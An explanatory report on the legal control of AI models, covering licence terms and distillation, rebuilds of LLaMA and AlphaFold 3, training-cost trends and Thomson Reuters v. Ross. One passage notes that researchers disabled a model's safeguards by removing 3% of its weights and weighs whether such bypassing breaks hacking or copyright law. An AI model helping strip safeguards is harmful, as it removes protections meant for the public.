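Without copyright, a developer has to rely mainly on contracts, and Henderson and Lemley raise several further problems. The easiest to fix is that users may not have accepted the terms. People who download Llama from the official source have to click to accept Meta's terms, while Stability AI's models were also available through a page that showed no terms. They concede that a company can satisfy the courts on this point with little effort.

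Bans on competing models have a more serious problem, which is that courts may refuse to enforce them as anticompetitive. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court applied the doctrine of copyright misuse and refused to enforce a software company's copyright because its licence barred customers from competing for 99 years. The same doctrine would threaten a developer that won copyright in its weights and used it to enforce a term like Llama 2's. If the developer sued for breach of contract instead, it could run into antitrust law or state rules against non-compete agreements. The Gemma terms and Llama 4's naming rule are less exposed because they allow competing models and only attach duties to them.

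Responsible-use terms have better prospects. Copyright law may preempt a ban that amounts to a restriction on copying, but a ban on impersonation protects privacy and a ban on malware protects the public. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific bans to do best. They also see some value in enforcing them, since a contract can cover some hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment prevents the government from banning. But a ban on medical uses might do more harm than good, and Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for researchers who test those measures.

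Developers can't easily turn these breaches into violations of other laws. Researchers have disabled a model's safeguards by removing 3% of its weights. Some scholars argue that bypassing safeguards could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. Henderson and Lemley doubt this, because a person who has downloaded the weights already has access to the entire model. The Supreme Court also held in 2021 that people do not violate that law by misusing access they are entitled to. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's guardrails does not break the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's rule against bypassing technical protections.

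A developer with a good claim may not want to bring it. Most developers trained their models on scraped websites, some of which forbid scraping, so winning could help those websites enforce their terms against the developer. Damages would also be hard to prove, particularly for a model the developer gives away.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer laws that ban harmful uses directly. They are sceptical of California's AI Transparency Act. Under the Act, providers' licences must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to add hidden labels to the content it generates. A provider that learns a licensee has disabled the labels must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley expect no one to enforce the licence term. But the Act itself requires the licensee to stop using the system after revocation, and that duty doesn't depend on copyright in the weights.

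### Contractual derivatives and open source

In *Shadow Derivatives*, Mark McCabe, a former chief intellectual property counsel at the outsourcing company Genpact, agrees that copyright doesn't cover weights. He worries that companies use contracts to control them anyway, and calls the result "contractual derivatives". In his main example, a bank improves a vendor's fraud detector by supplying transaction records and corrections. The contract gives the vendor every improvement, and the vendor sells the improved detector to the bank's competitors.

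McCabe wants courts to strike down only some of these terms. He proposes that they ask whether a contract gives one party exclusive control over learning that copyright law leaves free, whether the other party could see and value what it was giving up, and whether enforcing the contract would undermine copyright's limits. The main objection is that parties, especially large companies with lawyers, should be free to agree to such terms. McCabe replies that even these customers can't observe what a vendor's model learns from them and almost never negotiate over it.

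His reply is weaker against the Gemma terms. Google mentions distillation explicitly, and a developer who distils a model knows it is doing so. A court applying McCabe's questions might therefore accept that the developer consented. It would still have to decide whether requiring the developer to pass on a list of forbidden uses amounts to exclusive control. That is a much lighter burden than a ban on competing.

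The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, considered a stronger version in late 2025. Moming Duan had proposed a set of licences called ModelGo that defined derivatives much as Google does. One was copyleft, so anyone who distributed a distilled model would have had to release it under the same terms. Board member Josh Berkus asked whether this violated the rule that an open-source licence must not restrict other software, and whether it would have any effect in copyright law.

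In the forum discussion *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, one participant defended the clause as a contract with people who had downloaded the model and accepted the licence. A critic said this was like graphics software imposing licence terms on every image people made with it. The defender replied that the clause covered only models that depended on the original, not outputs in general, but conceded that it could not bind people who had only used an online service or collected published answers. The defender also conceded that proving that a particular small model came from a particular larger one would be expensive.

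In *Output derivatives clause*, Duan (2025) withdrew the copyleft licence for similar reasons, including the lack of any reliable way to verify distillation. Duan had drafted it after reports that Meta used Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen to refine a closed model called Avocado. Qwen's Apache licence and Google's terms for Gemma both allowed this. But if Meta wanted Avocado to perform similarly to Gemma, Google's terms required Meta to pass on Gemma's use restrictions when it released the model.

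Duan worried that large-scale distillation would push companies away from open releases and towards service agreements that forbid distillation, but noted that DeepSeek and Qwen had moved from custom licences to standard open ones. Google has since made the same move with Gemma 4, and Meta with Muse Glimmer.

### How often the terms survive

The duty to pass on restrictions works only if each distributor complies. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. It compared fine-tuned models with their parent models and found that licences tended to drift from restrictive to permissive, often in violation of the parent's terms.

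*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) audited 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. In 35.5% of the cases where a model went into an application, developers dropped the restrictive clauses by giving the application a permissive licence.

That percentage may overstate the number of breaches. A permissive licence on a GitHub project may cover only the project's own code, and a program that downloads the model from its original page each time doesn't redistribute it. Both studies compare declared licences, so they can't show how many users did something forbidden. They do show that many people who, like Ben, encounter a model further down the chain will not see the original terms. Google counted more than 100,000 variants of Gemma by April 2026, too many to check by hand.

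### A team that never downloaded the model

If a team trains a model as good as Gemma 3 from random weights on its own data, without downloading Gemma or accepting Google's terms, none of the three licences covers the result, even on paper. Google's definition and OpenRAIL-M cover a new model only if something from the original's weights or outputs was passed into it, so similar performance alone is not enough. Meta's naming rule also applies only to people who used Llama or its outputs.

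If the team trains on a public collection of Gemma's answers, the new model fits Google's definition of a derivative, but that definition affects only parties to the contract. Under Google's terms, using a derivative counts as accepting them. This is circular here, because the team's model is a derivative only under an agreement the team never made. Google can't rely on copyright either, because it claims no rights in the answers and the new model contains none of Gemma's weights. Whoever published the answers probably didn't break the terms, because the duty to pass the terms on doesn't apply to outputs.

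The team could also put its questions to Gemma through another company's website. Google requires that company to prohibit the uses Google forbids in its own agreement with users. If the company also had the team accept Google's full terms, the clause on imitations would bind the team as a contractual promise. If the website showed no terms, Google would have a claim against the company, but probably none against the team.

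Meta's naming rule has the same limit as OpenRAIL-M's definition. A team that trained on Llama answers it found online would not have to begin its model's name with "Llama". If it did so anyway, Meta might object on trademark grounds.

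## LLaMA and AlphaFold 3: restricted models rebuilt from published work

Outsiders have rebuilt two well-known restricted models, LLaMA and AlphaFold 3, mainly from what their owners published about them. LLaMA is a language model that Meta released in February 2023, and AlphaFold 3 is Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of biological molecules.

### LLaMA and OpenLLaMA

Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights under a non-commercial licence. The largest version had 65 billion weights. Meta reported in *LLaMA* (2023) that it had trained the model only on publicly available data, and that the 13-billion version outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but kept its weights secret, so LLaMA was itself an independently built equivalent of a closed model.

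LLaMA's weights soon leaked, and developers built many chatbots on Meta's models. But The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023) points out that the licence still allowed only research use. A cautious business would therefore have avoided the models even after Meta stopped sending takedown notices.

Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu trained a replacement for LLaMA, called OpenLLaMA, from random weights. They used RedPajama, a dataset that the company Together Computer released in April 2023 and built by following the LLaMA paper's description of its training data. The project went online on April 28, according to Ecosyste.ms. OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* describes versions with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A version with 13 billion weights was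 out by June 19. Stability AI provided the computing for it (Geng and Liu, 2023, *OpenLLaMA*).

OpenLLaMA scored about as well as LLaMA models of the same size on most benchmark tasks, but its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was not suitable for code.

Businesses therefore had a free substitute for the smaller LLaMA models about four months after Meta released the originals. Geng and Liu did not rebuild the 65-billion-parameter version. Meta does not appear to have objected to OpenLLaMA, and that July it released Llama 2 under a license that let most businesses use it.

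### AlphaFold 3 and its terms

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, so drug developers want to know what shape the two take together. AlphaFold 3 predicts this for combinations of proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company with the same parent. They described it in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, *Nature*, May 8, 2024).

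At first, scientists could read how AlphaFold 3 worked but could only use it through a Google website, which was free for non-commercial work. More than 1,000 of them signed a letter protesting the missing code, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. On November 11, Google released the code for running the model and began accepting requests for the weights.

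Google DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights sets out the main conditions. Only people working for universities and other non-commercial organisations may have the weights. They must get their copy directly from Google, and they may not share it outside their organisation. Each file contains an identifier that links it to the request. Users may publish the model's predictions if they state that Google's terms still apply to the predictions, but nobody may use these commercially or to train a similar model. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, notes that the website's terms include the same ban on training.

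Google DeepMind originally released AlphaFold 3's code under a non-commercial licence, but by June 2026 it was offering the code under Apache 2.0. The weights were still available only on request.

### Five rebuilds

The first rebuild came out two months before Google released any code.

| Model | Developer | Release | Months after the AlphaFold 3 paper | Licence | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
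|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Weights at first non-commercial, later Apache 2.0 | About level |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | MIT licence | About level, slightly behind on RNA and DNA |
| Boltz-2 | MIT and the drug company Recursion | June 2025 | 13 | Permissive | Slightly behind, more so on antibodies |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 17 | Apache 2.0 | Competitive on most kinds of molecule by March 2026 |
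| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 | Open source | Ahead, according to its developers |

Chai Discovery at first licensed Chai-1's weights only for non-commercial use, but it let companies use the model for free on its website, even for drug discovery (*Introducing Chai-1*, 2024). Google's ban on commercial use of AlphaFold 3 therefore lost much of its effect within four months.

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed comparison in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*. They tested their own model, Boltz-1, against Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 on 541 recently published structures and 66 from a prediction contest. AlphaFold 3 was slightly better overall, but the differences were within the margin of error for pairs of proteins and for proteins with small molecules. Some of the models' predictions were physically impossible, such as those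 with overlapping atoms. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's predictions passed all of the team's physical checks, compared with 97% for Boltz-1x, a later version of Boltz-1 that corrects such errors while it makes a prediction.

Boltz-1 also took much less computing to train. The team trained it for 68,000 steps on 128 examples at a time, while Google trained AlphaFold 3 for nearly 150,000 steps on 256 at a time. Wohlwend and colleagues put the difference at about a factor of four and attribute part of it to their own improvements.

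AlphaFold 3's performance on antibodies was harder to match. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-2*, found that their newer model had narrowed AlphaFold 3's lead but not closed it. The review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that on another benchmark, FoldBench, AlphaFold 3 predicted how antibodies attach to their targets with a success rate of 47.9%, significantly ahead of the other models. Many drugs are antibodies, so the restriction kept its commercial value for longer in antibody prediction.

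ByteDance may have caught up with AlphaFold 3 in 2026. There's AI For That's *Protenix* reports the project's claim that Protenix-v1 outperforms AlphaFold 3 on a range of benchmarks, with a model of similar size, training data from the same period and the same amount of computing per prediction. The developers made this comparison themselves, and teams tend to choose benchmarks that suit their models. Even if Protenix-v1 only matches AlphaFold 3, Google lost most of its advantage in less than two years.

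### Training without the forbidden predictions

Google's ban on training with AlphaFold 3's predictions could have mattered a great deal, because developers rebuilding the model wanted predicted structures to train on. Laboratories have determined the structures of only a small share of known proteins, so developers also train on an existing model's predictions, which is a form of distillation. Google itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold 2.

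Rebuilders could use predictions from the same older model, AlphaFold 2, because Google had released them for anyone to use, including companies. Wohlwend and colleagues trained Boltz-1 on laboratory structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and about 270,000 predicted structures from OpenFold, an earlier rebuild of AlphaFold 2. Passaro and colleagues trained Boltz-2 on newer laboratory structures, public simulations of moving molecules, and predictions from AlphaFold 2 and Boltz-1. Neither team lists any AlphaFold 3 predictions among its training data.

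The AlphaFold 3 paper describes a training set of predictions for 13 million protein sequences. The OpenFold Consortium made its own version of this set and published it with the rest of its training data. Less information is available about Chai-1 because Chai Discovery did not release the model's training code.

The Boltz teams did need AlphaFold 3's predictions for their comparisons, and the ban probably applied to these teams because it covered both ways of getting predictions, the website and the weights. They could still build a competitor by training on other data and using AlphaFold 3 only for comparison. Wohlwend and colleagues then published the predictions from every model they had tested. Someone who trained on those predictions without having accepted Google's terms would be in much the same position as the team that found Gemma's answers online. The identifier in the weights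 could help Google trace a leaked file, but it wouldn't show who had trained on published predictions.

Google wrote a broader ban for a later biology model. Its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* prohibit using the model's output to train any machine-learning model, not just a similar one, unless the terms expressly allow it.

There is no sign that Google objected to any of the five rebuilds. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, from August 2026, mentions no dispute. In it, John Moult, who co-founded the main protein prediction contest, says the team's breakup would do little harm "because other people are now doing it, too."

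Google would have had little basis to object unless it held a patent on the method. It had published the method, and the teams that listed their data had not used the forbidden predictions.

### What the paper gave the rebuilders, and what it left out

The AlphaFold 3 paper came with an unusually full description of the model, including pseudocode (a program's steps written out for human readers), diagrams of the network, tables of training settings, and a list of the public databases Google had used. Wohlwend and colleagues began by reproducing the model from this material.

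It also saved them from repeating most of Google's failed experiments, since they could start from a design that worked. But a paper rarely describes every rejected alternative, so rebuilders can't tell which of their own ideas Google had already ruled out. For example, the Boltz-1 team noticed that one published layer lacked a connection that usually makes a network easier to train, and they got better results when they added it. Full training runs cost too much, so they tested such changes on smaller models and could not measure how much each one helped the final model.

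Some settings were missing. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the OpenFold3 team had to do its best without them and that some differences from AlphaFold 3 remained. Neurosnap's *OpenFold3*, a software vendor's account, lists how the model sorts distances between atoms into ranges and the number of steps in some stages of training among the details that needed clarifying or adjusting.

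The processed data was probably a more serious gap. Rebuilders who had a list of public databases still had to clean the data, match up related sequences and generate millions of predictions. Wohlwend and colleagues think AlphaFold 3's small lead came from its extra predicted structures for RNA and DNA. Boltz-2's results support this, because the model improved most on RNA and on DNA attached to proteins, where Passaro and colleagues had added the most predicted structures. The OpenFold Consortium released its full training data only in March 2026, nearly two years after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Later rebuilders can download that data and skip most of this work.

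The people who rebuilt LLaMA had the same problem on a smaller scale. Meta trained LLaMA on public data but did not publish the processed dataset, so Together Computer had to assemble RedPajama before Geng and Liu could train their model on it.

### How long a restriction has practical force

A restriction on a model works in practice for as long as the people it excludes cannot afford to build an equivalent. That period is limited because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing.

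Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to measure this. They put models and benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same tests, and used it to estimate how fast training was becoming more efficient. Their estimate is about sixfold a year. If a model cost *C* to train, an equivalent would then cost *C*/6^*t* after *t* years. For a $100 million training run:

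- after one year, $100 million / 6 = about $17 million;
- after two years, $100 million / 36 = about $2.8 million;
- after three years, $100 million / 216 = about $460,000.

A rival with a budget of *B* has to wait log(*C*/*B*)/log 6 years. With $10 million, the wait is about 1.3 years, and with $1 million, about 2.6.

This calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and applies to the ability in question, and that the rival knows the latest methods and can get suitable data. It counts only the final training run, leaving out salaries and failed attempts. It also holds the price of computing constant, although that price has been falling.

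Andrej Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* calculates that training GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, originally cost about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the model in 24 hours for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. By the end of January 2026, his nanochat project could train a different model to a slightly higher benchmark score than GPT-2's in about three hours, for $73. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* reports that the record had fallen to 1.65 hours and $48 by March.

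The drop from $43,000 to $73 over seven years is about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. This is much slower than sixfold a year, even though it includes the benefit of better chips. At the sixfold rate, training a model as good as GPT-2 would have cost about 15 cents by 2026.

An older measurement gives a lower rate still. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. That is a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year, not counting cheaper hardware.

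| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After two years | After three years | Time until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.46 million | 1.3 years |
| 2.5-fold (GPT-2, including hardware) | $40 million | $16 million | $6.4 million | 2.5 years |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | $58 million | $34 million | $20 million | 4.3 years |

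The sixfold rate may be more accurate for a leading language model today, because many well-funded laboratories are trying to make such models cheaper. Few people had much reason to make GPT-2 cheaper, and its cost fell faster once Karpathy and others began competing to lower it, dropping about ninefold between the 2024 run and January 2026. But laboratories keep some of their best methods secret, so an outsider would benefit from only part of their progress. For a $100 million model and a rival with $10 million, 15 months to two and a half years seems a reasonable guess.

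A company that can already afford $100 million doesn't have to wait for costs to fall. It needs only time to do the work, which took between four months and about two years for AlphaFold 3, depending on how closely the rebuild had to match the original. A restriction can therefore delay a small laboratory much longer than a company the size of ByteDance. Donated computing narrows the difference, as Stability AI's help did for OpenLLaMA.

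Data can matter more than money or time in rebuilding a model. Meta and Google trained LLaMA and AlphaFold 3 largely on public data, which others could collect again. If a developer trains a model on private records, cheaper computing won't give a rival those records, but the rival may be able to recover some of what the model learned by training another model on its answers.

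## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: training a competitor on material derived from the original

Ross Intelligence, a startup, sold a legal search engine that competed with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Ross already had about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy, but to train its search engine it needed examples of which passage answers a given legal question. Only Westlaw had data close to this, because its editors had written about 28 million headnotes. Each headnote is a short summary of one point of law in an opinion and links to the passage it summarises.

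Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw to Ross, according to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then bought training material that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020 and won in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, on September 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use.

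### How Ross used the headnotes

The appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how Ross built the tool. A contractor, LegalEase Solutions, wrote about 25,000 memos with the help of a subcontractor. Each memo asked a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. Ross trained its program on the memos until it could recognise which passages responded well to a question.

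The drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. For instance, if a headnote stated that a landlord who accepts late rent can still evict the tenant, a drafter could ask whether a landlord who accepts late rent can still evict the tenant. The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross could therefore get both the headnote's wording and an editor's judgement about which passage went with it from Westlaw, but the infringement ruling is based on the wording.

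Users of Ross's product typed a question and got passages from public court opinions, and they never saw a headnote. But Ross advertised the product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross shut the service down in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, so Thomson Reuters no longer faced Ross as a competitor years before any court ruled on fair use.

### From a jury question to a ruling for Thomson Reuters

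In September 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting in the Delaware trial court, left most of the dispute to a jury, including whether copyright protected the headnotes and whether Ross's use was fair. As the trial approached, he studied the material more closely and invited both sides to argue the points again. On February 11, 2025, he decided that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair, the ABA Journal reported.

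Bibas arrived at that number by comparing the memo questions, the headnotes and the court opinions. Ross's expert had said that for a batch of 2,830 headnotes, the questions closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. The opinions matter because a drafter who took the wording from a judge would have copied nothing that Thomson Reuters owned. Bibas reviewed the batch and concluded that for 2,243 of the headnotes, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. The law firm FKKS notes that he saw no need for an expert on similarity because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

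US courts weigh four factors when they decide whether a use is fair. Two favoured Ross, because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross's product did not show them to the public. Bibas gave more weight to the other two, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. He found that Ross had taken the headnotes to make it easier to build a competing research tool. In assessing the market effect, he counted possible harm to Westlaw and to a potential market for AI training data.

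*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (Sag, 2025), a copyright scholar's critique, draws attention to the passage about training data. The argument for this kind of harm is circular, because an owner can describe any unpaid use as a lost licence fee, but the fee is lost only if the user needed permission. Thomson Reuters had also refused to license its content to Ross, so it did not lose a fee it wanted from Ross. It could still have sold training data to companies that did not compete with it, and it had used the headnotes to train its own search function.

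### The Third Circuit's reasoning

On appeal, Ross did not dispute that the contractors had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for what they did. The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross had made fair use of them.

According to Law360, Ross argued that an editor cannot turn a sentence from a court opinion into private property by isolating it. Westlaw instructed editors in its guidelines to generally follow the court's language, which gave this argument some support. But the editors also had to choose which point to summarise and which facts to include, and make each headnote understandable to someone who had not read the opinion. The court held that these choices showed the "minimal 'creative spark'" that copyright requires, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

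The court's treatment of merger has drawn more criticism. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect an expression if there are only a few ways to express the idea behind it, because protecting the expression would then amount to protecting the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use. The group, which promotes wide access to knowledge, had filed a brief supporting Ross before the ruling (Authors Alliance, 2025).

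There is a reasonable case for merger here, because an editor who has to state a legal rule accurately, in no more than 800 characters where possible, has few options, and small changes of wording can change the rule. However, the ruling covers only the 2,243 headnotes whose wording differed a lot from the judge's. For each of these, at least two people had found different ways to state the point. That doesn't prove there were many ways, but it makes merger less plausible than for headnotes that nearly repeat the opinion.

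The next issue was whether the copying was "transformative", meaning that it had a new purpose or character, which would make it more likely to be fair use. Ross said training a program was a different purpose from helping lawyers read opinions. According to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript, its lawyer relied at the June hearing on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, an April 2026 decision by the same court about online copies of building standards. Unlike headnotes, which never become part of the law, those standards had done so.

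The court accepted that training was "arguably" a slightly different use. But it regarded the training as an intermediate step towards a legal research platform, which Westlaw already was, and called Ross's use "minimally transformative at best".

Accolade and Connectix had also copied a competitor's work as an intermediate step, and the Ninth Circuit excused them. But Accolade had no other way to reach the unprotected functions in Sega's code. Using the headnotes was cheaper for Ross but not necessary, because it already had the opinions and could have paid lawyers to write questions from them. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports that Thomson Reuters made much the same point in opposing Ross's appeal.

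According to the opinion, Ross's executives hoped their product would be a substitute for Westlaw, and some firms did switch. Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had harmed an emerging market for licensed training data. The lost customers are better evidence of market harm, and they would count even if a court rejected the training-data argument as circular.

### What the ruling means for generative AI

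Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative, because it returned existing passages instead of writing new ones. Still, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the parties in pending AI lawsuits to test the reasoning almost immediately.

The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and had filed a brief for Thomson Reuters, welcomed the decision. The title of its commentary, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), suggests that the group thinks the court's reasoning extends to generative AI cases.

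Before the ruling, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, listed three differences between this case and the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and Ross competed more directly with the owner of the training material. The second difference helps authors, since a novel gets stronger protection than a headnote. The other two help AI developers, because a chatbot that can discuss a novel does not obviously replace it. The Copyright Alliance therefore has a good argument that training doesn't become fair merely because users never see the material, but it would be harder to show that the whole decision applies to those suits.

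A company that distils a rival's model is in some ways closer to Ross than those developers are, because it usually wants to sell the same kind of service to the same customers. The Third Circuit's reasoning about purpose would therefore count heavily against it if the rival owned the answers.

### Why the contractor did not make the memos independent

An intermediary protects a rebuilder from a copyright claim only if it passes on no protected material. Phoenix's engineers gave the programmer who wrote the new BIOS only a description of IBM's code. LegalEase was a similar intermediary between Westlaw and Ross, but its drafters passed on the wording of the headnotes.

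Ross conceded that it was responsible for the contractors, so the Third Circuit did not have to decide when a company is liable for copying by its suppliers. A company that finds a dataset online, and had no part in making it, could dispute its responsibility for any copying done to create it. But it would still copy the dataset to train on it, and copyright liability doesn't depend on knowing that the material belonged to someone. Bibas rejected Ross's defence of innocent infringement. So copyright could apply to a company that has accepted no terms, but only if the dataset contains someone's protected expression.

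The ruling also leaves competitors free to build a product that does what Ross's did. The court held that Ross had used particular headnotes unlawfully, but not that Thomson Reuters owned the idea of answering plain-language questions with passages from opinions. Another company could commission 25,000 memos from lawyers who worked only from the opinions, and train a search engine on them to do the same job. It would have to pay for the editorial work that Ross got from Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters' copyright here mainly stops competitors from avoiding that cost.

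### Who owns a model's answers

Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in what Westlaw's human editors write. A language model's answers usually have no human author, so US copyright doesn't protect them, and typing a question doesn't make the user their author. If nobody owns an answer, training on it infringes no copyright in it, and a court has no reason to consider fair use, even if the rebuilt model competes with the original as openly as Ross competed with Westlaw.

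Some answers do contain human authorship. If a novelist asks the model to correct a chapter, the novelist's words remain protected in the corrected version, but the novelist holds the copyright in them, not the developer. OpenAI's terms of use also assign to the user whatever rights OpenAI might have in an answer, so a rebuilder who collects answers through its own account would hold any such rights. It may still be bound by a promise not to train a competing model on those answers, because owning a text doesn't release anyone from a contract about how to use it.

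A developer could have a claim like Thomson Reuters' over text that its staff wrote. Many developers pay people to write example answers for training, which are probably their closest equivalent to headnotes. If a rival's contractor obtained those answers and lightly reworded them, the rival would be in Ross's position. The same could happen if a legal assistant quoted headnotes in its replies. Anyone who trained a student model on those replies would be copying the headnotes, even without knowing their source. For the great majority of the model's answers, though, the developer has no copyright to enforce and needs a contract.

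### Fastcase v. Alexi: the same dispute under a contract

In November 2025 the legal research company Fastcase sued Alexi, a Canadian company that sells AI tools to lawyers, in federal court in Washington. Alexi had licensed Fastcase's collection of case law in 2021. Fastcase alleged that the licence limited the data to internal research, and that Alexi had trained AI models on the data and built a competing research service. Alexi denied breaking the agreement. Fastcase also brought trademark and trade secret claims.

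Unlike Ross, Alexi had a licence. Fastcase can therefore rely on the contract without proving that its material is original, an issue that took up much of the Westlaw case, because a contract can restrict the use of material that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence for telephone listings on that basis.

Preemption is the obvious risk for Fastcase. Judges wrote the opinions, much as songwriters wrote the lyrics Genius published, so a court that followed the *Genius* ruling might refuse to enforce a ban on copying the opinions. Fastcase would answer that it supplied the collection privately, for a stated purpose, to a company that had negotiated for it. That makes its case stronger than one based on terms posted on a public website. Even so, a competitor that gathered the same opinions from the courts' websites would owe Fastcase nothing.

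## Claude, GPT and the distillation disputes

Developers own little of what their models write, so they rely mainly on their terms of service to prevent distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid them from using Claude to train competing models. In 2026 both companies accused Chinese laboratories of collecting their models' answers on a huge scale, and members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to punish the practice.

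### How a student learns from its teacher

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the standard way to train a student on a teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *i* the probability *pᵢ* and the student gives it *qᵢ*, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

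*L* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the", and the teacher gives "coffee" 70%, "tea" 20% and "milk" 10%. A student that gives them 50%, 30% and 20% has a loss of 0.89. The loss is lowest, at 0.80, when the student's percentages match the teacher's.

The small probabilities help because they show which wrong answers are nearly right. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a program that recognises pictures is far more likely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot, though both chances are tiny. To bring out these differences, they divide each model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the small probabilities larger. If the correct answer is known, they also add a term to the loss that rewards the student for giving it.

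Commercial services generally return an answer's text without the full probabilities behind it, so the rebuilder trains the student on the teacher's answers like any other text. The loss at each step is −log *q* for the token the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "coffee", the student above has a loss of 0.69, and training pushes it towards certainty in "coffee". But if the rebuilder asks many times, the teacher will also write "tea" and "milk" in its usual proportions, and the student's average loss is again 0.89. A rebuilder can therefore get the same information from text alone, but needs many more answers.

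Distillers can also use a teacher without having the student imitate its text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A training program can use such grades to reward the student's own attempts. Other distillers have a teacher invent tasks for the student to practise on.

### Alpaca, and what a student may not learn

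In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford showed in *Alpaca* how cheap distillation could be. They started with 175 tasks that people had written and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the results in three hours, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of them preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

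OpenAI's terms already banned using its output to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues cited this ban, LLaMA's licence and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures as reasons for limiting Alpaca to academic research. But they also published the 52,000 OpenAI answers used to train Alpaca, so other people could train on them without an OpenAI account.

The near tie probably made Alpaca look better than it was. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that people rated similar imitation models as competitive with ChatGPT. But these models had learned ChatGPT's style more readily than its knowledge. On more targeted tests, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training examples covered well.

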